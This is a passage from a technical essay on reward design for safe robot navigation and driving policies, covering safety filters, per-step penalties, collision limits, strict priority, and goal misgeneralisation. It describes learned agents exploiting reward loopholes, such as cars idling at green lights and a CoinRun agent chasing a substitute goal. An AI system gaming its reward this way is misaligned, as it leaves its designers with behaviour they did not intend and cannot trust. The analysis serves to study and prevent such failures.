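The learned policy loses 35 points each time the emergency brake comes on, so it can learn from near misses without crashing. On its own this penalty would be close to a safety-only reward, so Srouji and colleagues also penalise low speed, departures from the operator's command and closeness to obstacles. If the operator asks for full speed and the robot goes half a metre per second slower, it loses about 4 points every tenth of a second, so in nine-tenths of a second it loses about as many points as it would for an emergency stop.

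They compared SAFER with simpler systems built from its parts. An experienced operator drove set routes for an hour with each one. In separate tests, a program drove the robot towards a half-closed door and towards a person walking straight at it, with 30 trials of each:

| System | Average speed (m/s) | Collisions in an hour | Doorway: got through / collided | Person: got past / collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
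| No protection | 0.47 | 14 | not tested | not tested |
| Emergency braking only | 0.31 | 4 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 9 |
| Braking and standard search | 0.44 | 2 | 23 / 2 | 22 / 3 |
| Braking and learned policy | 0.53 | 3 | 19 / 5 | 23 / 6 |
| SAFER | 0.51 | 1 | 27 / 0 | 28 / 1 |

Emergency braking alone prevented most of the collisions on the routes but cut the robot's speed by a third. In 27 of the 30 doorway trials, the robot avoided a collision but didn't get into the room. A collision-only evaluation would count all 27 as successes. The full system was both faster and safer than braking alone, so the extra terms didn't force a trade-off between speed and safety here. The comparison is based on few collisions, though, and the researchers built all of the systems themselves.

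### Safety and liveness

A filter that brakes in front of every doorway does what its designer specified, but the specification lacks what computer scientists call a liveness property. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For the delivery robot, "never collide" is a safety property and "deliver the parcel eventually" is a liveness property.

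A collision violates a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. Eventually delivering a parcel is a liveness property, and no finite record can prove that the robot has violated it, because a robot that hasn't delivered after an hour might still deliver in the next minute. For a test to detect a failure to deliver, an engineer has to set a deadline. "Deliver within 100 steps" is, strictly speaking, a safety property, since the bad event is reaching step 100 with the parcel still on board.

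A filter can prevent collisions by blocking actions, but blocking alone cannot complete a delivery. A safety-only reward is therefore enough only if another component provides liveness and the filter allows the actions that component needs.

### The freezing robot

Crowds make it hard for a filter to leave enough room. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem". A robot that predicts each pedestrian's path separately becomes less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose its forecast for each person widens by half a metre to either side every second. After two seconds, the forecasts for two people walking abreast could cover a four-metre-wide corridor. Every path appears unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a needless detour.

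Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts are not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Even if the robot could predict perfectly where people would walk if it weren't there, there may be no gap wide enough for it. People get through crowds because they make room for one another. A planner that treats pedestrians as moving obstacles leaves out this cooperation, so it can fail to find a safe path where a person would walk through.

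Their solution was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. The model starts with where each person seems to be heading, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two come too close. The robot follows its own part of the most likely combination. In effect, the robot moves aside a little for others, and its plan assumes they will do the same.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested this approach in a busy university cafeteria, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015). Over 488 runs, a planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one. A planner based on the dynamic window approach, the standard search that SAFER builds on, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. The results undermine the idea that freezing is at least safe. Similarly, the cautious cars in BehaviorBench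 collided slightly more often than the normal ones.

Relying on cooperation is also risky, because a pedestrian looking at a phone may not step aside. In *Frozone* (2020), Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues instead proposed a robot that predicts where pedestrians are about to leave it without a way through and steers around that area early. This approach depends less on pedestrians cooperating, but it works only if the robot has somewhere else to go. In a packed corridor, the robot must still either wait or expect people to make room, and a collision-only reward gives it no reason to do anything but wait.

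### When stopping does harm

A filter is easiest to justify if it has a harmless fallback. Stopping is usually harmless for an indoor delivery robot. An aircraft can't stop, so ACAS X has to choose between manoeuvres that each carry some risk. In SAFER's encounters with a walking person, the robot could stop, but emergency braking alone led to nine collisions in 30 trials, probably because a stationary robot is still in the way of someone who keeps walking.

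Stopping causes more disruption when many vehicles do it at once, as driverless taxis have shown. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm what they see. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests caused delays, and some cars stood still while they waited.

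Waymo's explanation concerns a queue for human confirmation and gives no reason to think that the cars had learned from a collision-only reward. The incident is relevant because it shows that stopping, the fallback, can do more harm when many cars do it at once. One car that waits a minute at a junction delays its passenger by a minute, but many cars stopped by the same power cut can block buses and emergency vehicles and slow down the remote workers who could get them moving. A designer who estimates the harm of a stop from single incidents will miss these effects.

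A fallback can also injure someone directly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Because its software had misclassified the collision, it then carried out its standard manoeuvre of pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is normally the safer choice, but the system didn't have the information it needed to determine whether it was safe this time.

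### What the separation requires

The filter also has to be accurate in the situations the task controller takes it into. If it learns by driving on its own with a collision-only reward, it may spend most of its time standing in an empty part of the map and get little practice with fast traffic. The task controller will then take it into situations it hasn't seen. Razin and colleagues showed for linear controllers that perfect performance in the training situations does not guarantee good performance in others.

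Both learned safeguards deal with this by including the task in the training or the calculation. Cao and colleagues run a new search from the car's actual position at every decision and begin it with the actual driving policy. Srouji and colleagues collected their training data while a person drove the robot along normal routes and tried to crash it. A designer who later replaces the task controller with a faster one should expect to repeat this work.

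A reward for safety alone can be enough for the filter if the task controller is competent, the filter is accurate in the situations that controller reaches, and the fallback has little downside wherever the filter might use it. Something outside the reward, such as the threshold that Cao and colleagues used, must also limit needless interventions. If any of these conditions fails, the designer needs either a richer reward or a different arrangement, such as a single policy trained under a limit on its collision rate.

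The filter and the task controller can each work well and still leave the robot stuck. In the earlier example, the filter stopped the robot 0.4 metres from a pallet. The smallest future distance can't be greater than the present one, so the value is now at most 0.4 metres, below the 0.5-metre margin, and the filter keeps the brakes on. If the task controller commands the robot to back away and take the detour, the filter overrides that command too, and the robot stays where it is until somebody moves the pallet. To avoid this, the filter can check the proposed action as well as the present position, and allow any action that raises the value.

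A different avoidance action can trap the robot in a loop. Suppose the filter makes the robot reverse until the value exceeds 0.5 metres again. The task controller then resumes control and drives forward, because the direct route is still the shortest. The filter makes the robot reverse again, and the cycle repeats for the rest of the episode. Making the robot reverse further each time slows the cycle but doesn't end it. There is no collision and the return is 0, so neither the reward nor a count of collisions reveals the problem.

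The task controller can end the cycle by taking the detour, but nothing prompts it to change its plan unless it receives a signal that the filter has overridden it. The filter can report each override so that the task controller marks the direct route as blocked and plans again. If the task controller learns by trial and error, the designer can instead train it with the filter switched on and reward it for arriving. Trying the direct route then means driving back and forth for 100 steps without a delivery, while the detour delivers the parcel in 20.

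## How can task quality be added without weakening safety?

A designer who wants one policy both to deliver parcels and to avoid collisions has to include delivery in the training objective. Usually the designer adds a delivery term to the reward and chooses its weight. The designer can also cap the collision rate and optimise delivery within that limit, or use delivery only to choose between equally safe policies. Each method can make the delivery robot take its detour, but they differ in what the robot does when something blocks the detour or makes it slightly risky.

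### A charge for every step

Suppose the robot still loses 1 for a collision and also loses c for every step until the parcel arrives. If the parcel never arrives, the robot loses 100c over the 100 steps.

| Plan | Expected return | c = 0.0001 | c = 0.0005 | c = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or circle | −100c | −0.010 | −0.050 | −0.200 |
| Detour | −20c | **−0.002** | **−0.010** | −0.040 |
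| Direct | −0.01 − 10c | −0.011 | −0.015 | **−0.030** |

With any per-step penalty c above zero, the detour scores better than waiting or circling. It also beats the direct route as long as 20c is less than 0.01 + 10c, or c is below 0.001. At that boundary, saving ten steps is worth a 1% chance of a collision, so one collision counts as much as 1,000 steps, or 1/c steps in general. Between 0 and 0.001, the penalty breaks the tie among the three safe plans but is too small to make the risky one win.

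That range shrinks if a fallen tree blocks the detour. The penalty for waiting is then 100c and the expected penalty for the direct route is 0.01 + 10c, so the robot goes direct once c exceeds about 0.00011. With c = 0.0005, the robot avoids a 1% collision risk when the detour is open but accepts it when the detour is blocked. One collision counts as much as 2,000 steps in both cases, but the direct route saves 10 steps when the detour is open and 90 when it is blocked. A designer who tested the robot only with the detour open would not have seen it take the risk.

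The figure of 90 steps depends on the time limit. In a 1,000-step episode, waiting would incur a total penalty of 1,000c, and the threshold would fall to about 0.00001. Designers may choose a time limit just to keep training short, but it also determines the total penalty for never arriving.

If c is tiny, estimation error can again decide between the plans. The detour's lead over waiting is 80c, so at c = 0.00001 it is only 0.0008, less than the earlier estimation error of 0.001. The detour's lead over the direct route is 0.01 − 10c. The two leads are equal, at about 0.009, when c ≈ 0.00011, so this value of c gives the most protection against errors in either direction.

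A larger per-step penalty c is dangerous if collisions end the episode, because crashing then stops further penalties. Crashing on the first step gives a total penalty of 1 + c and waiting gives 100c, so crashing scores higher once c exceeds about 0.01. A robot with an open route can do better than either, since even the direct route gives a total penalty of only about 0.11. The danger arises when the robot is boxed in, or early in training before it has found a route. The simulated arm that collapsed to a 100% collision rate trained under similar conditions.

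### The exchange rates in published rewards

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. Four identify definite faults: hints in the reward that may change which policy is best, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn. The other four identify warning signs: a missing term, two terms that measure the same outcome, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

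They reviewed 19 publications on driving and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of a successful drive, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Under seven of the nine rewards, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-road standards. They describe CARLA's original reward as giving 1 point per metre of progress and subtracting 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, they estimate 1,003 points for a successful drive, 501 for a crash halfway and 0 for a parked car.

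The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before parking became the better choice. If a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, the two options score the same when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing a junction. It subtracts 0.01 for each fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across:

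- A parked car runs out the 20-second limit and scores −1.
- A successful four-second crossing scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash after two seconds scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.

Solving for p gives about 0.835, or roughly five successful crossings per crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward a car that crashes once every 0.11 kilometres scores as well as one that stays parked. The other reward, with its speed-dependent collision penalty of 1000 × (v² + 0.5), breaks even at 1.02 kilometres per collision. That penalty is large, but a parked car also loses 120 points when it reaches the time limit.

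Knox and colleagues compared these figures with crash records for American drivers. By their rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine rewards allows 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 have. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator also counts scrapes, so the true gap is probably smaller, though scrapes are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

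A reward that lets arriving outweigh a collision doesn't always produce a dangerous car. Under the reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, a car that hits something once and then arrives scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while one that stays put scores 0. Yet after training, an average of 99.81% of cars in each unseen scene reached their goals and 0.44% of road users collided. The goals came from recordings of human drivers who had all reached them, apparently without crashing, so the simulated cars, like the delivery robot when its detour is open, seldom had to choose between arriving and staying safe.

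One reason to set collision penalties low is that a car that still drives badly may learn from a realistic penalty not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives competently, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

They also suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. For the delivery robot, suppose an average collision costs $500 and each step of delay costs 10 cents. One collision then costs as much as 5,000 steps of delay, so c is 0.0002, and the robot takes the detour when it is open and goes direct when it isn't. The firm can check the $500 against its repair bills and injury claims, which is harder to do for a weight of 0.0002.

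### Hints that become goals

Designers often add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. These rewarded cars for keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A reward for not changing lanes would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

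In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small car-like robot to get out of dead ends. The robot earned 500 points for escaping and lost 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. To discourage it from freezing, they also rewarded it at every step for its speed plus its turning rate, whatever the direction. At full speed with its wheels fully turned, it would earn about 4.6 points per step. Shuttling back and forth for a whole 500-step episode would therefore earn about 2,300 points, more than four times the reward for escaping. The trained robot nevertheless escaped from more dead ends than the classical planners they compared it with. A robot may not learn to exploit a loophole in its reward, but longer training gives it more chances to do so.

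In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer chooses a function Φ that scores how promising each situation is, such as minus the distance to the destination, and adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to the reward at each step. Without discounting, these additions sum to Φ at the end of the episode minus Φ at the start, and a robot that drives in a circle gains nothing. If the designer sets Φ to zero whenever an episode ends, every policy receives the same total from a given start.

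For the same reason, shaping of this kind can't replace a term missing from the reward. If it were added to a collision-only reward, waiting would still be exactly as good as delivering the parcel. Shaping can help the robot find the detour sooner once the reward includes a time penalty.

### Fewer terms

When a reward has many terms, it is hard to predict what a policy will learn to do. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw in Roach, a popular CARLA reward that adds up terms for speed, position and heading. Some cars trained on it waited at green lights. A car gets reward for matching its desired speed, which is zero at a red light, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time. A car could therefore sit through a short green phase and get more reward for standing still when the light turned red again.

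Their alternative is built around progress:

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft factors) − T

The soft factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for progress while the car is speeding, for example. A collision ends the episode, and the penalty T subtracts 1 more point. A car can earn at most 100 points, so it gains nothing by waiting at a light.

They trained cars on both rewards with two mini-batch sizes, meaning the number of experiences that the algorithm averages in each update. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction:

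| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, cars trained on the Roach reward failed to drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car still scores well for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the updates and make it harder for training to leave a poor solution. Because the CaRL reward works with large mini-batches, they could train on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as in earlier work. The score rose to 64.

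With each reward at its better mini-batch size, the results are 38 and 34, a difference within the variation between training runs. Most of the later improvement therefore came from more training, which the simpler reward made possible.

The CaRL reward would fail Knox and colleagues' comparison with a parked car, because crashing halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty, T, small so that a car isn't penalized for setting off while it is still learning. A car that crashes mainly loses the points for the rest of the route, so it loses less as it nears its destination. With 1% of the route left, a crash loses only 2 points, 1 for the remaining route and 1 for the penalty.

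Without discounting, the delivery robot's detour would score 100 and the direct route 99.49, if the direct route's rare collisions happen halfway. But with γ = 0.99 and steady progress, the detour is worth about 91.1 and the direct route about 95.1, so the robot takes the direct route. Jaeger and colleagues include no term for urgency because discounting already supplies it. In their design, the discount factor helps determine how much collision risk the robot accepts to save time, though few designers would think of it as a safety setting.

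Rewarding progress also has a drawback, as Knox and colleagues point out. A car that always stops halfway earns the same reward as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but they would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

### A limit on collisions

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem with a second running total. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. Each step produces a reward and a cost, and the aim is to

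maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit.

Suppose the delivery robot's chance of a collision must be at most d, and its return is minus the number of steps until arrival. With d = 0, the robot takes the detour. With d = 0.005, the limit allows the direct route on half its trips, so the robot chooses between the two routes at random with equal probability and averages 15 steps. With d = 0.01 or more, it always takes the direct route.

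A limit on the collision rate works best when an outside body, such as a regulator or an insurer, has already set an acceptable rate. The designer can then use that rate without converting it into a penalty per step. But the limit applies to an average. A robot that serves two streets equally often could meet a limit of 0.5% by always taking the direct route in one street and never in the other, and the people in the first street would bear all the risk.

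The objective also doesn't reward the robot for reducing risk below the limit. Suppose d is 0.02 and a new ten-step path opens that carries no risk. The new path ties with the direct route, because both take ten steps and meet the limit.

### Training with a changing price

Many methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price for collisions. The robot minimises

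expected steps + λ × (collision rate − d)

and the algorithm raises λ when the collision rate is above d and lowers it when the rate is below. At a price of λ steps per collision, the direct route costs 10 + 0.01λ and the detour costs 20, ignoring the part that is the same for both. They tie at λ = 1,000, the same exchange rate as before.

Suppose d = 0.005 and each update changes λ by 10,000 times the difference between the collision rate and the limit:

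| Update | λ | Cheaper plan | Collision rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 975 | Direct | 1% | +50 |
| 2 | 1,025 | Detour | 0% | −50 |
| 3 | 975 | Direct | 1% | +50 |

The cycle never ends. The robot averages 15 steps over all the updates and meets the limit on average, but no single update produces the policy the designer asked for. If training stops after an odd-numbered update, the robot breaks the limit on every trip. Smaller updates keep λ closer to 1,000, but the robot still switches between the same two plans. In practice, a network changes gradually, so the switching is less abrupt, and a designer can average the policies from many updates.

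The measured collision rate is also noisy. The robot has a 37% chance of making 100 trips by the direct route without a collision, and the algorithm would then lower the collision penalty even though the robot's true collision rate was over the limit.

Hazra and colleagues report that multiplier methods tend to oscillate and violate their limits, and are very sensitive to their settings. Earlier researchers damped the oscillation with a PID controller, which responds to the trend in an error as well as its size. Hazra and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty curve. Above the limit, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. Below it, the policy receives a bonus that grows with its safety margin but gradually levels off.

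The bonus for extra margin levels off to prevent excessive caution. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond, and the shortest path runs close to the water. If extra margin kept earning a bonus, the robot might take such a wide path that it never reached the rock. The paper reports a better balance of safety and return than earlier methods in simulated benchmarks, and derives a bound on the error that the penalty introduces.

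The designer still has to choose the penalty's strength and how quickly the bonus levels off. In the delivery example with d = 0.005, a strength of 2,000 steps per collision and a levelling-off scale of 1 would make the robot take the detour every time instead of half the time. Collision rates in this example differ by at most 0.01, so a bonus with a scale of 1 hardly levels off.

### Safety strictly first

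A designer can also give safety strict priority over everything else. Under a lexicographic ordering, the robot first finds the plans with the lowest collision risk and then picks the fastest of them. Waiting, circling and taking the detour all pass the first stage, and the robot then picks the detour because it is the fastest.

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues extended this idea to driving with "rulebooks". Each rule measures how badly a manoeuvre violates it, and the designer ranks the rules by priority. The ranking can be partial, so the designer can put comfort and lane-keeping below avoiding injury without ranking comfort against lane-keeping.

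Strict priority suits cases where a completely safe way to do the task is nearly always available, such as a slow robot in a fenced yard. If the detour is blocked, only waiting and circling are free of risk, so the robot doesn't deliver the parcel. Waiting and circling also tie on time, since neither gets the robot to its destination, and the designer would need a third rule, perhaps on battery use, to stop it from circling all day. The robot would still wait if the parcel were urgent medicine and the risk on the direct route were one in a billion.

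Estimation error causes a more practical difficulty because it almost always breaks exact ties. In the earlier example, one training run overestimated the value of waiting by 0.001. A robot that applied strict priority to those estimates would rank waiting as the single safest plan and never compare times.

The usual remedy is to count plans as tied if their estimated risks are close enough. If every estimate is within 0.001 of the truth, two safe plans can appear up to 0.002 apart, and the direct route will appear at least 0.008 worse than the safest plan. Any tolerance between those values will therefore tie the safe plans and exclude the direct route. But with a tolerance of 0.005, the robot ignores an extra risk of 0.004 and rejects one of 0.006, however much it would improve the task. The extra risks can also add up if the robot applies a tolerance to each movement. For example, 100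 steps with an extra risk of 0.0001 each are about as dangerous as the direct route.

The next table compares the methods when the detour is clear, when it is blocked, and when it carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of a collision:

| Method | Detour clear | Detour blocked | Detour slightly risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, c = 0.0001 | Detour | No delivery | Detour |
| Charge, c = 0.0005 | Detour | Direct | Detour |
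| Charge, c = 0.002 | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Limit, d = 0 | Detour | No delivery | No delivery |
| Limit, d = 0.005 | Half direct, half detour | Half direct, half no delivery | About half direct, half detour |
| Strict priority | Detour | No delivery | No delivery |

With the smallest charge, the robot refuses a 1% risk and accepts a 0.01% risk, which is probably what the dispatcher would want. Whether the detour is clear or blocked, the results are the same as under strict priority, because the robot can save at most 90 steps, and these are worth less than avoiding a 1% risk. To guarantee the same results as strict priority for risks as small as one in a million, c would have to be below about 0.00000001. The detour would then score less than a millionth higher than waiting, a difference far too small for training to detect.

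### Weights that stay adjustable

Designers who don't yet know the right reward weights can train a single policy for many sets of them. Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) does this by reward conditioning, in which each simulated driver observes its own randomly drawn weights along with the traffic. The cautious, normal and aggressive driving styles in BehaviorBench come from the same method. *Pictura* (2026) also uses it, in a simulator that shows each driver the road in perspective, and redraws most of the weights at the start of every episode.

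The delivery robot could train with c drawn between 0 and 0.002 in each episode. It would learn to take the detour when c is below 0.001 and the direct route when c is above it. The dispatcher could then lower c near a school without retraining. But if c had never exceeded 0.0001 in training, the robot would have had little practice with the direct route, and its response to c = 0.002 could not be relied on.

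A network could also learn to ignore the weights, so Sisask and colleagues checked whether the weights had any effect. They had assigned each driver a preferred position within 30 centimetres of the lane's centre. The drivers' actual positions clustered closely around the assigned ones, except near the right-hand extreme, where the drivers may not have had enough room.

Every weight in the range still lets progress along the route offset a crash. In that system, a driver with the highest collision weight loses 2 points for a crash at 10 metres per second and gains 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. The crash therefore cancels out eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. It also ends the driver's run, so the driver loses any reward it would have earned later. A driver with a weight of 0.1 loses only 0.2 for the same crash, less than one waypoint, and its run continues. Such drivers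 are useful in training because they make the traffic varied, but nobody would want to deploy one.

Distelzweig and colleagues call Gigaflow's approach highly effective, and Sisask and colleagues cite its result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. But the approach needs a lot of training, and Gigaflow trained for ten days on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Distelzweig and colleagues add that the designer must still search for a good distribution of weights.

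### Learning quality from human drivers

Some qualities are hard to turn into a reward term. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general rule for telling whether a car has yielded at a junction, although a human observer usually can. Recordings of human driving contain many examples of yielding, so a designer can train a reference policy on them and have the new policy keep the reference policy's behavior wherever the reward doesn't favor one action over another.

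*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play, and gives a safety reason for doing so. Policies that learn only from copies of themselves may behave in ways people can't predict, and so fail to coordinate with them.

Even a small amount of human data may help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often trained cars caused collisions among rule-based traffic:

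| Maps used in training | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |

Thirty minutes of demonstrations helped more than three hours did, so more imitation is not always safer. Variety in the training maps mattered more than either amount of demonstration. With 1,000 maps and no human data, the rate was 5.8%.

Imitation alone is a poor way to learn safety. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, the two best entries in a 2024 contest for realistic simulated drivers collided in 5–6% of scenarios, although the human drivers they imitated rarely or never did. A car that copies people can drift slightly off their path into situations the recordings don't cover, and recordings of safe driving contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

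In *CorrectionPlanner*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a planner in two stages. It first imitates human drivers, then learns by reinforcement, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. In the second stage, a drive with a collision scores −1, and any other drive is scored by its progress relative to the human driver, up to 1. They leave out comfort and everything else because extra terms complicate training, but they include progress because a planner might otherwise crawl to avoid collisions. A learned critic predicts collisions a short time ahead, and the planner revises any movement the critic rejects. They report a collision rate more than 20% lower than that of other learned planners on recorded traffic scenes.

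This reward gives a crash −1 and a parked car 0, so it passes the comparison that seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed. But a completed drive scores only 1, so setting off has a higher expected score than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 50%. If no safe route is available, any further caution has to come from the critic and the habits of the human drivers.

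## Why may the gap appear only in deployment, and how can it be found earlier?

A penalty for every step makes the delivery robot take the detour, but it doesn't determine how the robot finds its way. Two robots can take the same route in training for different reasons, and the difference may show only after a deployment shift, when they meet situations that training didn't include. A difference can also be present throughout training without lowering the reward, because the simulator leaves out the harm it causes.

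### Two robots on the same detour

Suppose a wall runs along the left side of the detour and ends at the customer's door. One training run produces a robot that heads for the door, and another produces a robot that keeps the wall one metre to its left. Following the wall may be easier to learn because it takes only one distance reading. Both robots make the same movements and arrive after 20 steps, so measuring these journeys cannot distinguish them. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) shows experimentally that policies can visit the same states and take the same actions while relying on different features of what they observe.

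The firm then moves the wall so that it encloses a storage area. The way to the door is still clear, but the second robot now drives round and round the storage area:

| Robot | Wall | Parcel arrives | Collision-only return | Return with a charge of 0.0005 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the door | Original | After 20 steps | 0 | −0.01 |
| Follows the wall | Original | After 20 steps | 0 | −0.01 |
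| Heads for the door | Moved | After 20 steps | 0 | −0.01 |
| Follows the wall | Moved | Never | 0 | −0.05 |

With the charge, the wall-follower's return drops after the move, so a firm that keeps recording the return will notice. Under the collision-only reward, the return is 0 in every row, so the wall-follower would still be optimal however often the firm moved the wall during training.

### Costs that the simulator leaves out

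Suppose both robots head for the door, but one slows down gradually before each corner and the other brakes hard. They arrive at the same time and the simulated brakes never wear out, so they get the same return even with a penalty for each step.

Real brakes wear. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot probably cannot observe the wear on its own motors and joints, and that such hidden changes often make a machine respond differently over time. If wear reduces the robot's braking from 2 to 1.25 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 2 metres per second grows from 1 metre to 1.6 metres. Because the reward penalised collisions but ignored how late the robot brakes, a policy could learn to brake at the last safe moment, and months later, when the brakes have worn, it will hit things.

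A designer can catch this problem in the simulator by counting hard brakes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting each part of a reward separately, and counting violations of each safety limit separately, because a single total hides how a policy trades them off. Designers should also measure qualities that have no term in the reward. This wouldn't expose the wall-follower, though, because there is nothing unusual to count in the original yard.

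### Equal scores and unequal failures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) had already described this problem in supervised learning. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the data. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair, the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second,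 less than 5%. The starting point of the fitting procedure determines which forecast it produces.

They found the same effect in large networks. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the network's initial weights. On ordinary test images, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation hurt some networks much more than others, and accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting which. A larger classifier trained on far more data varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50), so scale alone didn't remove the problem.

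### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known case in reinforcement learning, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with levels full of obstacles and enemies. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles competently. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation, a term Rohin Shah proposed. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what it was trained for.

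The agent might have been running to the wall rather than to the right, since the coin had always stood next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

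The CoinRun agent resembles the wall-follower, but it earned its 10 points only for reaching the coin, so its score fell when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues use this drop in score to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward, under which an agent does something unintended and still scores well. By their criterion, a wall-follower trained with a penalty for each step has misgeneralised, but one trained on collisions alone has a badly specified reward, because its score is perfect wherever the wall is.

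The remedies differ too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to head for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Varying the levels helps because the reward distinguishes between the coin and the end of the level once they are apart, but varying the yards does not teach a robot to deliver if its reward is the same whether or not it does.

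### How much variety is enough?

Two per cent is not enough for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse on three maze tasks and varied the share of mazes in which the intended goal and a substitute called for different behaviour. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that went to the corner would usually reach the cheese. With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the substitute in two of the tasks until the goals called for different behaviour in about 10% of the mazes. In the third task, 1% was enough for it to pursue the intended goal.

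They also prove that ordinary training can fail in this way, and the argument also applies to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each delivery and the wall is in a new place in 1% of training yards. The wall-follower averages at least 0.99, and the robot that heads for the door averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may produce either robot.

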